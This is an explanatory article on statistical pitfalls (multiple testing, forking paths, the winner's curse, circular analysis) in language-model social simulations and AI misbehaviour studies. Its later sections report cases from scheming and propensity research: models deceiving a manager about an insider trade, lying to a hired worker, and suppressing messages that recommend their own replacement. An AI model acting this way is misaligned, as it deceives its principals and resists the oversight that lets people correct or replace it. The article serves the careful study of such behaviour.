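# False discoveries when language-model social simulations are run across many prompts, personas, scenarios and judges

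## How a violation rate is measured in a simulated society

A language-model social simulation is a computer experiment in which several AI agents, each playing a character, talk, trade and make decisions in an invented setting such as a town or a government. Some researchers use these simulations to model how people behave in groups. Others study how the AI models themselves behave when they have a role and something to gain. These researchers often report a violation rate, the percentage of simulations in which an agent broke a stated rule. The rate can change with the model, prompt wording, characters, scenario and judging criteria, so researchers repeat the simulation under many combinations of these and compare the rates. A false discovery occurs when a high rate in one combination comes from chance or from how the researcher selected it, and would not recur in new simulations. How easily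 that happens depends on how precisely researchers can measure each rate.

### Agents, a game master and a trace

The standard tool is Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) modeled it on tabletop role-playing games, where players say what their characters attempt and a game master decides what happens.

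In Concordia, the players are agents that run on a language model. The researcher gives each one a persona made up of a name, a goal, a character and a set of memories. On an agent's turn, the program gathers relevant memories and recent events into a short text about the agent and its situation. The language model reads this text and writes, in plain English, what the agent tries to do next. The game master, which also runs on a language model, turns the attempted action into an event statement, the official record of what happened. It then sends each agent what that agent could have observed. The game master can also keep track of "grounded variables" such as money or votes, and it can refuse a payment larger than the payer's balance.

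*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the Concordia library that lets the designer build the game master from parts. Ordinary code can set some of the rules, and the language model can make up the rest. If the game master invents a bribe for the sake of the story, the violation rate rises even though no agent chose to be corrupt. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) used Concordia to simulate governments and see how often officials abuse their positions, and they barred the game master from introducing corruption of its own.

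Almost every step of a simulation is random. If z is the text that describes the current state, the agent's action a is drawn from the model's distribution p(· | z), and the game master's event is then drawn from p(· | z, a). A hidden payment may therefore occur in only one of two simulations that start identically.

A run is one execution of the simulation from start to finish. Its trace is the ordered record of messages, actions and events. The configuration is everything the researcher sets beforehand, including the model, the prompt wording, the personas, the scenario variant and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are. For example, United Nations University's form-based builder for Concordia has fields for the premise, each agent's goal and memories, the type of game master, the order in which agents act and the number of steps. It can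 also launch batches of runs over a range of temperatures and lengths.

A sweep is the set of configurations that a researcher runs. One good reason to run a sweep is that language models often react to the exact wording of a prompt. The original Concordia paper therefore recommends varying the details that should not matter and checking that they don't.

### From a rule to a number

To check a rule such as "no agent conceals a payment" on a trace, one has to restate it as a condition that the trace either satisfies or violates, for example "every payment is eventually disclosed".

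Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules of this form in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. One of their formulas is G(search → F cite). G means "at every point in the trace" and F means "at that point or later", so the formula requires a citation to follow every search. Substituting payments and disclosures gives

G(pay → F disclose).

This has a hole in it. A single disclosure at the very end would clear every earlier payment, including payments that it never mentioned. The repair is to go through the payments one at a time and require, for each payment x in the trace,

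G(pay(x) → F disclose(x)).

A program can now read a finished trace and return "satisfied" or "violated". The trace has to be finished because an agent that has disclosed nothing by step 30 may still disclose something at step 35.

A program can easily find payments if money is a grounded variable. Disclosures are harder to find because they can require interpretation, as when an agent tells its colleagues that it has "settled things" with a contractor. For such questions researchers use a judge, usually another language model with a written rubric, which will sometimes be wrong. S P and Kumaraguru cut each trace into segments of roughly equal length and had a language model score every segment for corruption. A run counted as a violation if at least one segment passed fixed thresholds for severity and confidence. They counted runs rather than segments because the share of corrupt segments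 depends on where the trace is cut.

Either way, each run is scored 1 (violation) or 0 (no violation). The probability that a run under the chosen configuration breaks the rule is p. If k of n runs break it, the estimate of p is k/n.

Computer scientists call this procedure statistical model checking. Ordinary model checking computes the exact probability that a system satisfies a property, but it needs a full mathematical description of the system, and nobody has one for a society of language models. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) surveys the alternative, which is to simulate the system repeatedly, check the property on each trace and use statistics to bound the error. This requires only that the system can be run and that a finite trace is enough to determine whether the property holds.

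Legay and Delahaye warn that the method works only for fully random systems and fails for those that also contain choices with no probabilities attached. The wording of a prompt is such a choice, because the researcher picks it. The probability that these agents conceal a payment therefore has no definite value until someone fixes the configuration or states a rule for drawing one at random.

### How many runs a given precision takes

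Suppose the researcher wants the estimate to lie within ε of the true p, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, give the classical answer, which goes back to an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959. For n independent runs, the probability that the estimate comes out too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit holds for an estimate that is too low. The two together must not exceed δ:

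2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. Dividing ln(40), which is about 3.689, by 0.005 gives 737.8, so the researcher needs 738 runs.

That gives an accuracy of plus or minus five percentage points, which is useless if the violations of interest occur in 2% of runs. The required number of runs is proportional to 1/ε², so an error of one point takes 18,445 runs. Budde and colleagues advise against using this formula to estimate probabilities because it requires more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same one-point error. The interval is also much narrower when p is close to 0, which is where one hopes a violation rate will be. The older formula is still useful for rough planning. For example, it gives an error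 of about 19 points for 50 runs.

### One configuration, tested

Suppose a researcher runs one configuration 50 times and finds a violation of the rule in 4 runs. The estimated violation rate is 8%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 2.2% to 19.2%.

This is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeatedly computed such intervals from valid data, at least 95% of them would contain the true rate. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the whole series of intervals, not the probability that any single one contains the true rate.

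Often the researcher has a narrower question, such as whether the true rate is above 2%. A test starts from the opposite assumption, the null hypothesis, which here is that p is at most 2%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Among the rates that the null hypothesis allows, 2% makes high counts most likely, so the calculation uses that value. With p = 0.02 and 50 runs, the binomial probabilities are:

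| Violating runs out of 50 | Probability if p = 2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.364 |
| 1 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.061 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 |

The p-value for 4 violations is therefore 0.018. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, and 4 is the smallest count that meets this threshold. Three violations, an observed rate of 6%, have a p-value of about 0.08 (0.061 + 0.018). Even with no violations in 50 runs, the 95% interval for the violation rate extends to 7.1%.

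The p-value of 0.018 is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis that the true rate is 2% or lower, so it cannot be the probability that this hypothesis is true. Greenland and colleagues list that interpretation among the common mistakes. They also point out a rarely stated assumption, that nobody selected the result for presentation because its p-value was small. A researcher with one configuration can easily satisfy that assumption.

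### Why runs are scarce

If runs were free, the researcher could do 18,445 of them and stop worrying about chance. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding a language model changes the cost of a simulation that used to be almost free.

The study started from Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents from two groups live on a grid and an agent with too few neighbours of its own group moves to an empty cell. The grid had 400 cells, about 80% of them occupied. One agent used a language model on a local machine to sort its neighbours into similar and different based on their self-descriptions, which were either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". The other agents compared group labels as usual. MultiVeStA, a statistical model checker, then estimated the average share of contented agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals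 at most 0.1 wide.

Twenty simulations were enough for both versions. The original ran all twenty in about 2 seconds. The version with one language-model agent took 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, because each run made 61 calls to the model at about 7.3 seconds per call. The results of the two versions were statistically indistinguishable.

An interval 0.1 wide is equivalent to plus or minus 0.05, for which the formula above requires 738 runs. Blando and colleagues used fewer mainly because they were measuring something easier. A share averaged over some 320 agents varies little between runs, while a violation either happens in a run or does not. The formula is also conservative, and MultiVeStA stops once the interval looks narrow enough, which can overstate the confidence. At the study's speed of about seven and a half minutes per run, 738 runs would take almost four days.

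Simulations in which every agent uses a language model vary a lot in running time. S P and Kumaraguru expect a run of 40 steps to take two to five minutes. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) advertises a way to resume a two-hour run that fails at step 18 of 20.

Published studies use few runs. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of personality and polarization among simulated social-media users, used 3 to 8 runs per experimental condition. S P and Kumaraguru used 8 to 12 for each pairing of a model with a form of government, and they reported exact confidence intervals. In one pairing, 1 of 10 runs met their broadest definition of a governance failure, which gives a rate of 10% with an interval from 0.3% to 44.5%.

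### A sweep of 120 configurations

Imagine a researcher who has built a town council in Concordia. The agents award contracts and can pay one another, and the rule is that no agent conceals a payment. The language model and the sampling settings stay the same throughout. The researcher varies the rest:

- 5 prompt wordings, from a bare "disclose all payments" to a full paragraph on the council's code of conduct
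- 4 persona sets, which differ in how ambitious the councillors are and how well they know one another
- 6 scenario variants, such as a tight budget, an approaching election or a contractor who is a councillor's cousin

Combining every wording with every persona set and every scenario gives 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 configurations. This is a reasonable number, since the code that S P and Kumaraguru wrote for a second version of their simulation crosses six settings to produce 144.

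Each configuration gets 50 runs, for a total of 6,000. If each run takes two to five minutes, the full set takes 200 to 500 hours of computing when run one after another. Using the planning formula's 738 runs per configuration would raise the total to 88,560 runs.

The researcher wants to know whether any of the 120 configurations breaks the rule in more than 2% of its runs. For each configuration, the null hypothesis is that its true violation rate is at most 2%. The researcher will test this using the number of violations among the configuration's 50 runs in the sweep.

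## How trying many configurations produces false findings

Suppose the councillors conceal a payment in exactly 2% of runs under every wording, persona set and scenario. The null hypothesis, that the true rate is at most 2%, is then true in all 120 configurations, so every configuration that passes the significance test is a false discovery.

### Multiple testing

A single test gives a false alarm with some probability a. If m tests are independent, the probability that none of them does so is (1 − a)^m, and the probability of at least one false alarm is

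1 − (1 − a)^m.

If no real effects exist and each test uses the conventional 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% across 20 independent tests and 99.8% across 120. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

The town-council tests have a false-positive rate below 5% because violations come in whole numbers. The smallest significant count is 4 out of 50, and a configuration with a true rate of 2% has a 0.0178 probability of producing at least that many. If all 120 configurations have that true rate and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − 0.0178)^120, or about 0.88.

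| Configurations tested, all with a true rate of 2% | Chance that at least one shows 4 or more violations (8%) | Chance that at least one shows 5 or more (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 30% | 6% |
| 120 | 88% | 32% |

On average, two of the 120 configurations will reach 4 violations. The researcher could pick one and report that its councillors concealed payments in 8% of runs, with a p-value of 0.018. That p-value would be calculated correctly, but it applies only to a configuration chosen before the runs. The probability that at least one of the 120 configurations reaches 4 violations is 0.88.

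If readers saw all 120 counts, the top two would look unremarkable. Chance alone would give about 44 configurations with no violations, 45 with one, 22 with two, 7 with three and 2 with four or more.

More runs per configuration would not reduce the number of false alarms. With 500 runs each, the smallest significant count is 16, a rate of 3.2%, and the chance that some configuration reaches it is over 99%. But the false alarms would be smaller, and reporting a rate of 3.2% is much less misleading than reporting 8%. The 88% chance is also the highest the null hypothesis allows. If the true rate were 1% everywhere, the chance of at least 4 violations in some configuration would drop to about 17%. Formal corrections, covered later, set the threshold according to the number of tests.

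### Forking paths

Few researchers would knowingly run 120 tests and publish only the best. The usual name for that sort of thing is p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a p-value falls below 0.05. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher who runs a single test can have the same problem. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A p-value describes how the researcher's procedure would perform in imaginary repetitions of the study if the null hypothesis were true.
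2. The procedure includes every choice that depends on the data, such as which runs to exclude and which groups to compare.
3. A scientific hypothesis usually leaves those choices open, because many different statistical results would fit it.
4. With different data, the researcher would have made different choices, just as reasonable, and some of those would also have led to a significant result.
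5. The true probability of a false alarm therefore covers all of these paths, and it is higher than the p-value for the one path that the researcher took.

Suppose a researcher runs a smaller town council simulation with one wording, one persona set and the six scenarios, 50 times per scenario, expecting pressure to make councillors hide payments. The election scenario shows 4 violations and no other scenario shows more than 2. The researcher tests only the election scenario, because an election is a form of pressure, and gets a p-value of 0.018. The same reasoning would have justified testing the scenario with a tight budget. If the researcher would have tested whichever scenario reached 4 violations, the chance of a significant result when nothing differs is 1 − (1 − 0.0178)^6, or about 10%.

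Michael Wiebe, a doctoral student in economics, asked Gelman whether forking paths differ from multiple testing, and Gelman published the question in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018). Mathematically, they differ little. Gelman and Loken write T(y; φ(y)) for a test of data y whose details φ depend on those data. Deliberate fishing is the special case in which φ(y) always selects the best result. The practical difference is that someone who fishes knows there were many tests, while someone on a forking path remembers only one.

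Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, prefers "forking paths" to "p-hacking" because the term "p-hacking" can make honest scientists look like cheats. It can also lead researchers who know they did not cheat to think their work is fine.

The fourth step is the most open to question, because nobody can observe what a researcher would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken accept that criticising a paper on these grounds may seem unfair, but reply that anyone who uses p-values has already agreed to reason about data that never occurred. They also point to choices that visibly depended on the data. In a study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistribution, an effect in the American sample became significant only after the researchers dropped two survey items that correlated poorly with the rest. That is a respectable reason to drop an item. Rubin (2017),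 in a discussion also titled *The garden of forking paths*, uses the same kind of decision to show that a fork arises because an item would pass the reliability check in some samples and be dropped in others.

Gelman and Loken argue that forming a hypothesis in advance does not rule out a false finding if the theory behind it could also explain other results. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported in 2011 that students could foresee where an erotic picture would appear on a screen. Bem and two colleagues later defended the finding by saying that earlier experiments had led them to predict a positive effect for erotic pictures in particular. Gelman and Loken did not dispute this, but replied that the theory would have fit other results too. If the students had done significantly worse on erotic pictures, for example, one could have said that arousal interfered with their foresight.

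The argument does not apply to an analysis whose details really were fixed beforehand. Gelman and Loken list that case separately, as a test with a preregistered φ, and they object that the papers they discuss show no sign of it. In the small town council, a researcher who had named the election scenario before the first run could report 0.018 at face value. But fixing the analysis in advance does not correct for multiple testing, so a researcher who committed to 120 uncorrected tests would still face the 88%.

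### The winner's curse

Selection also exaggerates the size of a result. A measured rate is the true rate plus chance error, and the configuration with the highest measured rate usually has a positive error. This upward bias is called the winner's curse. If every configuration of the town council has a true rate of 2%, the highest of the 120 counts averages about 4.3 violations, or 8.5%. Another 50 runs of that configuration would contain one violation on average.

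Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in programs that repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions. In their main study, a small model starts with a one-sentence instruction for a task such as classifying messages from bank customers. In each of 20 rounds, a model writes four new versions of the instruction. The program scores them on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, and under the simplest rule it keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the program never used for selection.

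The study tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs per condition and hypotheses written down before the first run. With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on the 600 unused questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations but not in the fourth (p = 0.058).

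The bias in the measured improvement followed the same pattern. Across all the selection rules tested, the program's own scores overstated the improvement by 10.8 points with 16 questions, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. The real improvement with 16 questions averaged 6.2 points, so the measured gain was nearly three times the real one. In a follow-up that began with an already competent instruction, scores on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0.

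Hu and Tang also give a formula for a single round of selection on fresh questions. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e that of their independent measurement errors. The share of the visible spread that reflects true differences is

h² = s² / (s² + e²).

The best of K candidates then looks better than it is by an average of

(1 − h²) × κ × √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. Trying more candidates raises the bias, and measuring each one more precisely lowers it.

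In the town council s is zero, so h² is also zero and the winner's whole lead is noise. The standard error of one rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 50), or 1.98 points, and κ for 120 configurations is about 2.57, which gives a bias of 5.1 points. The exact bias is 6.5 points. The formula underestimates it because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, while counts of rare events have a longer tail on the high side. For rare violations, the winner's curse is therefore likely to be somewhat worse than the formula predicts.

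One remedy is shrinkage, which keeps only the fraction h² of the winner's lead over the average candidate and needs no new data. The other is to measure the winner again on fresh data. Hu and Tang compared the two. Each cell below gives the average bias in the measured improvement, followed by the root-mean-square error (the typical size of the error in a single case), both in percentage points.

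| How the improvement is measured | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection questions | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Same score after shrinkage | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| Score on 64 fresh questions | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |

Shrinkage removes most of the average bias, but this is partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. With 16 questions and the simplest selection rule, it left biases between −8.5 and +5.8 points in individual settings. All the candidates answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises every score, and the spread between candidates does not reveal this. Separate simulations of a town council have no shared questions, but a judge that makes the same mistake in every configuration would cause a similar error that the spread does not reveal.

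When instructions were selected on 16 questions, fresh data gave a much more accurate estimate than the original score. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 new questions took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used in the search. With 256 selection questions, the original score was more accurate. It was slightly biased, but its typical error was smaller because it rested on four times as many questions as the fresh check. A fresh sample therefore has to be reasonably large to improve on a big sample with a small bias.

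A second study of the winner's curse, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tuned prompts for 11 language models on university-level mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets. It then scored each shortlist of prompts on a separate set of questions. Reporting the highest score overstated the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. The paper's own method repeatedly splits the questions, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. Its results were within 0.2 points of the reference on average.

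Most of that gap comes from how the reference is defined, not from chance. The reference is the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt at random, with only slightly better odds for higher-scoring prompts. A prompt with 35% accuracy gets 5% more weight than one with 30%, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. The score of a prompt that really is better than average then counts as overstated. When Xu and colleagues compared each method with what it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for their own method. The winner's curse can therefore be minor when the measurements are precise, but Hu and Tang found that with 16 questions per candidate it could exceed the real improvement.

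### Circular analysis

Researchers usually want to know why violations happen as well as how often. A natural way to test a suspected cause is to remove it from a scenario that produces violations and see whether the rate falls. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, explains how this test can go wrong.

Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which an AI system faces replacement, and the system behaves well. The researcher changes the wording and details until it misbehaves, then deletes only the threat of replacement and sees less misbehaviour. Almost any change would tend to lower the rate at this point, because the researcher chose details that produced misbehaviour together with the threat. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme cases to be followed by more ordinary ones. It would therefore be a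 mistake to conclude from the drop that the model was trying to preserve itself. Järviniemi and colleagues call this mistake circular analysis, because the search that produced the scenario also shaped the evidence about what caused the misbehaviour.

Fresh runs do not fix this problem. In an invented example, a researcher can choose from many wordings, each with a threat version and a no-threat version. Each version independently has a one-in-ten chance of a true violation rate of 10%, and otherwise its rate is zero. The mean rate is therefore 1% for both kinds of version, and the threat makes no difference on average. A researcher who searches only among the threat versions will end up with one whose rate is 10%. That is ten times the expected rate for the no-threat version of the same wording, so the threat appears to increase violations. A million fresh runs of both versions would most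 likely confirm the difference. The difference is real for that wording, but it is not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

Järviniemi and colleagues faced this problem. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, and for some they had to try around a dozen modifications. To limit the circularity, they tested each modification on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the factors they wanted to study, looking for changes that raised the average rate of misbehaviour across combinations. In the invented example, this means choosing a wording by its average rate over both versions, so that the choice doesn't favour the threat version.

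The study covered 23 language models in 11 test environments. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert about AI. The team varied 12 factors. Six should matter to a system that acts strategically. These included a threat to the AI, a conflict between its goals and human goals, and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material and the scenario's date. A language-model judge decided whether each of 628,653 samples contained the unwanted behaviour.

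The team had preregistered its research questions and analysis, that is, published them with a time stamp beforehand. It then fitted a logistic regression:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

Here b sets the baseline for a given model and environment, and each c gives the effect of one factor F. The effects multiply the odds of a violation, so the analysis can compare them between environments where misbehaviour is rare and environments where it is common. For example, doubling the odds raises a violation rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

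Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, with the strategic share slightly over half. For most of the 17 models with enough data, that share was between 30% and 70%, and it did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to act against human wishes, and telling it whether to act independently. Among the large effects of goals and goal conflicts, 92% went in the expected direction. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little influence, which is some evidence against the models calculating consequences.

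More capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflicts, but with a good deal of variation. Some of the largest effects came from recent Claude models in an environment where the user asks the AI to send an email opposing an urgent purchase. The models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, which counted as a violation. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have been harmless caution.

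The method was still partly circular, because the team more often sampled the conditions it expected to cause trouble, with a goal conflict in 75% of samples and a stated goal in 89%. Those conditions had more influence on the search for modifications, which may have exaggerated their effects. The team judges this a minor limitation but does not measure it. The environments are also not typical, even with random sampling, because the team built them to produce misbehaviour, and some models said in their reasoning that they suspected a test. The departures from the preregistered plan look harmless. The team left out three expensive models and made two small changes to the statistics that barely affected the results.

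### One violation as proof that a failure is possible

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi and colleagues) was partly a response to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the same institute. The critique compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that humans do not share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe had signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Such anecdotes impressed people until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

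Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking examples in research on scheming, along with missing control conditions and scenarios that steer a model towards the behaviour being studied. One of their examples is the much-repeated story that GPT-4 hired an online worker to get past a test meant to block bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

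One example can be enough, depending on the claim. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn showed a model hiding an insider trade from its manager. They called their result "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often this behavior would happen. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise accept deliberate searching when the aim is only to show that a safeguard can fail.

This reply is right about what the agents can do. At a true rate of 2%, an agent conceals a payment in about 120 of the town council's 6,000 runs. Any one of those traces, if the judge has read it correctly, proves that these agents can break the rule, no matter how many configurations the researcher tried first.

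Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but they say that judging the risk also requires knowing how likely the behaviour is and whether it recurs. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which. If a configuration chosen in advance produces one violation in 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.05% to 10.6%.

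## When configurations truly differ: what a single rate means

So far, every configuration of the town council has had a true violation rate of 2%, and the differences in their results came from chance. Suppose instead that the councillors conceal a payment in 10% of runs when the prompt contains only the instruction "disclose all payments" and the scenario applies pressure (a tight budget, an approaching election or a contractor who is a councillor's cousin). These conditions cover 12 configurations (1 wording × 4 persona sets × 3 scenarios). In the other 108, the true rate is 1%.

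The measured rates now vary both because the true rates differ (s in the winner's-curse formula) and by chance (e). Their variance is about

s² + e², where e² is the average of p(1 − p)/n

and n is the number of runs per configuration. Only e depends on n.

| Runs per configuration | Spread from real differences (s) | Spread from chance (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
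| 5,000 | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |

Chance accounts for about a third of the variance at 50 runs and almost none at 5,000, where the 12 configurations are still nine points above the rest.

Correcting for multiple testing does not remove this difference either, because the 12 configurations really do exceed 2% and a correction is meant to keep such results. The researcher's mistake is to write that "the councillors conceal payments in 10% of runs" without mentioning the bare wording. That statement is true of only 12 of the 120 configurations, but fresh runs of the same 12 would seem to confirm it.

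### One persona in three formats

Differences of this kind can be very large even when the text hardly changes. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

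Both players had the same persona, a strategic participant who wants to maximize its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent. The persona came as plain prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. With the prose version, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds. With the list, it cooperated in 23.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 62.0 to 88.3 points. The team tested four models, with 30 runs per condition:

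| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to list | Change in cooperation, prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

Every change except GPT-5.2's 1.2 points remained statistically significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more often with the table than with the list, even though the two contain the same four phrases word for word, apart from headings and row labels. Wording therefore seems not to explain the effect of format, although the prose version does phrase a few things differently from the list. Describing the game in moral terms had a smaller effect, raising GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds moved it by at most 6.2 points.

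The "butterfly effect" of the title is the idea that a small change in one agent's behaviour can grow as other agents react to it. To test this, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the opponent's last move. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against the programs, but by 75.2 against a copy of itself. The effect also grew for Claude Haiku (from 31.5 to 77.7 points) and Gemini (from 7.0 to 35.7), but shrank for DeepSeek (from 10.1 to 1.3).

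This pattern holds only for prose and list. Going from prose to table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 58.9 points against the programs but by only 1.2 against its copy. The effect on Claude Haiku also shrank, from 42.9 to 14.3 points. Whether interaction amplifies the effect of a format change therefore depends on the formats as well as the model.

It is also unclear how much of this comes from interaction. The prompt described the opponent as following a fixed policy in games against a program, but as another model with the same prompt framing in games between two models. The second description gives a player a reason to cooperate that it would not have against a program. An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), contains a result that fits this explanation. Against the program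 that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. That is the largest gap the payoffs allow, so it must have defected in nearly every round with the table and cooperated in nearly every round with the prose. Yet two copies with the table cooperated with each other about 97% of the time. Either way, a researcher cannot assume that the result of testing a prompt on one agent will carry over to a society of agents.

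The second experiment in the butterfly-effect paper simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Over 15 rounds, agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The team wrote the personas either as bullet points or as prose. GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but with prose personas they addressed agents with other opinions 5.2 points more often. Switching from bullet points to prose lowered the share of interactions within the same opinion group by 5.1 points for GPT-5.2 but raised it by 7.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

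The two papers report different results for some of the other settings in this network. In the earlier paper, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber (p = 0.014 on one measure and 0.003 on another), while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the later paper, the number of posts made almost no difference and the activity level had a clear effect. Chance may explain the reversal, or some detail of the setup may have changed. The effect of the persona list on GPT-5.2's cooperation was similar in both papers, at 76 points in the earlier one and 75.2 in the later one.

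### Larger sweeps

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, asked language models to predict how 85 real people had answered two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins tested 252 configurations, combining nine models at different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort with three amounts of demographic information and three ways of presenting the questions.

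Among the real people, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. Among the simulated people, it ranged from −0.26 to 0.71 across configurations. Some of that range is chance, because each correlation comes from at most 85 simulated people. If all 232 configurations with usable data had shared a true correlation of 0.21, their average, chance alone would have produced results from about −0.1 to 0.5. The observed range is clearly wider, so at least some of the configurations truly differ.

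The evidence on single settings is weaker. The most accurate of the 232 configurations gave a correlation of 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Cummins presents these differences as effects of temperature, but a gap of 0.24 between two samples of this size could easily be chance. And because that configuration was chosen for its accuracy, the versions at other temperatures would tend to look worse even if temperature had no effect.

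Configurations that did well on one criterion, such as ranking people correctly, often did poorly on another, such as matching the distribution of answers, so a researcher cannot rely on one configuration for everything. The journal version, *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models*, adds a test on a published simulation of survey respondents. Across 66 alternative configurations, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

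Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an even larger sweep on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The sweep covered 2,430 specifications, which were every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of mentioning the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from this set and report consistent, human-like anchoring across model families.

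Some of this range comes from choices that are not arbitrary. How far away the number is and how the experimenter mentions it could well affect people too. So a wide range of results does not by itself mean that a finding is fragile. To judge whether it is, one has to know which differences should matter for the claim and which quantity the claim is about.

### Four quantities that a sweep can estimate

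Statisticians call the quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand. Let p(c) be the true violation rate of configuration c, and let w(c) be the weight that the researcher gives it, with all the weights adding up to 1. A sweep can then estimate at least four things:

- the rate at one named configuration, p(c)
- the average over a stated distribution of configurations, Σ w(c) p(c)
- the maximum, which is the largest p(c) in the set
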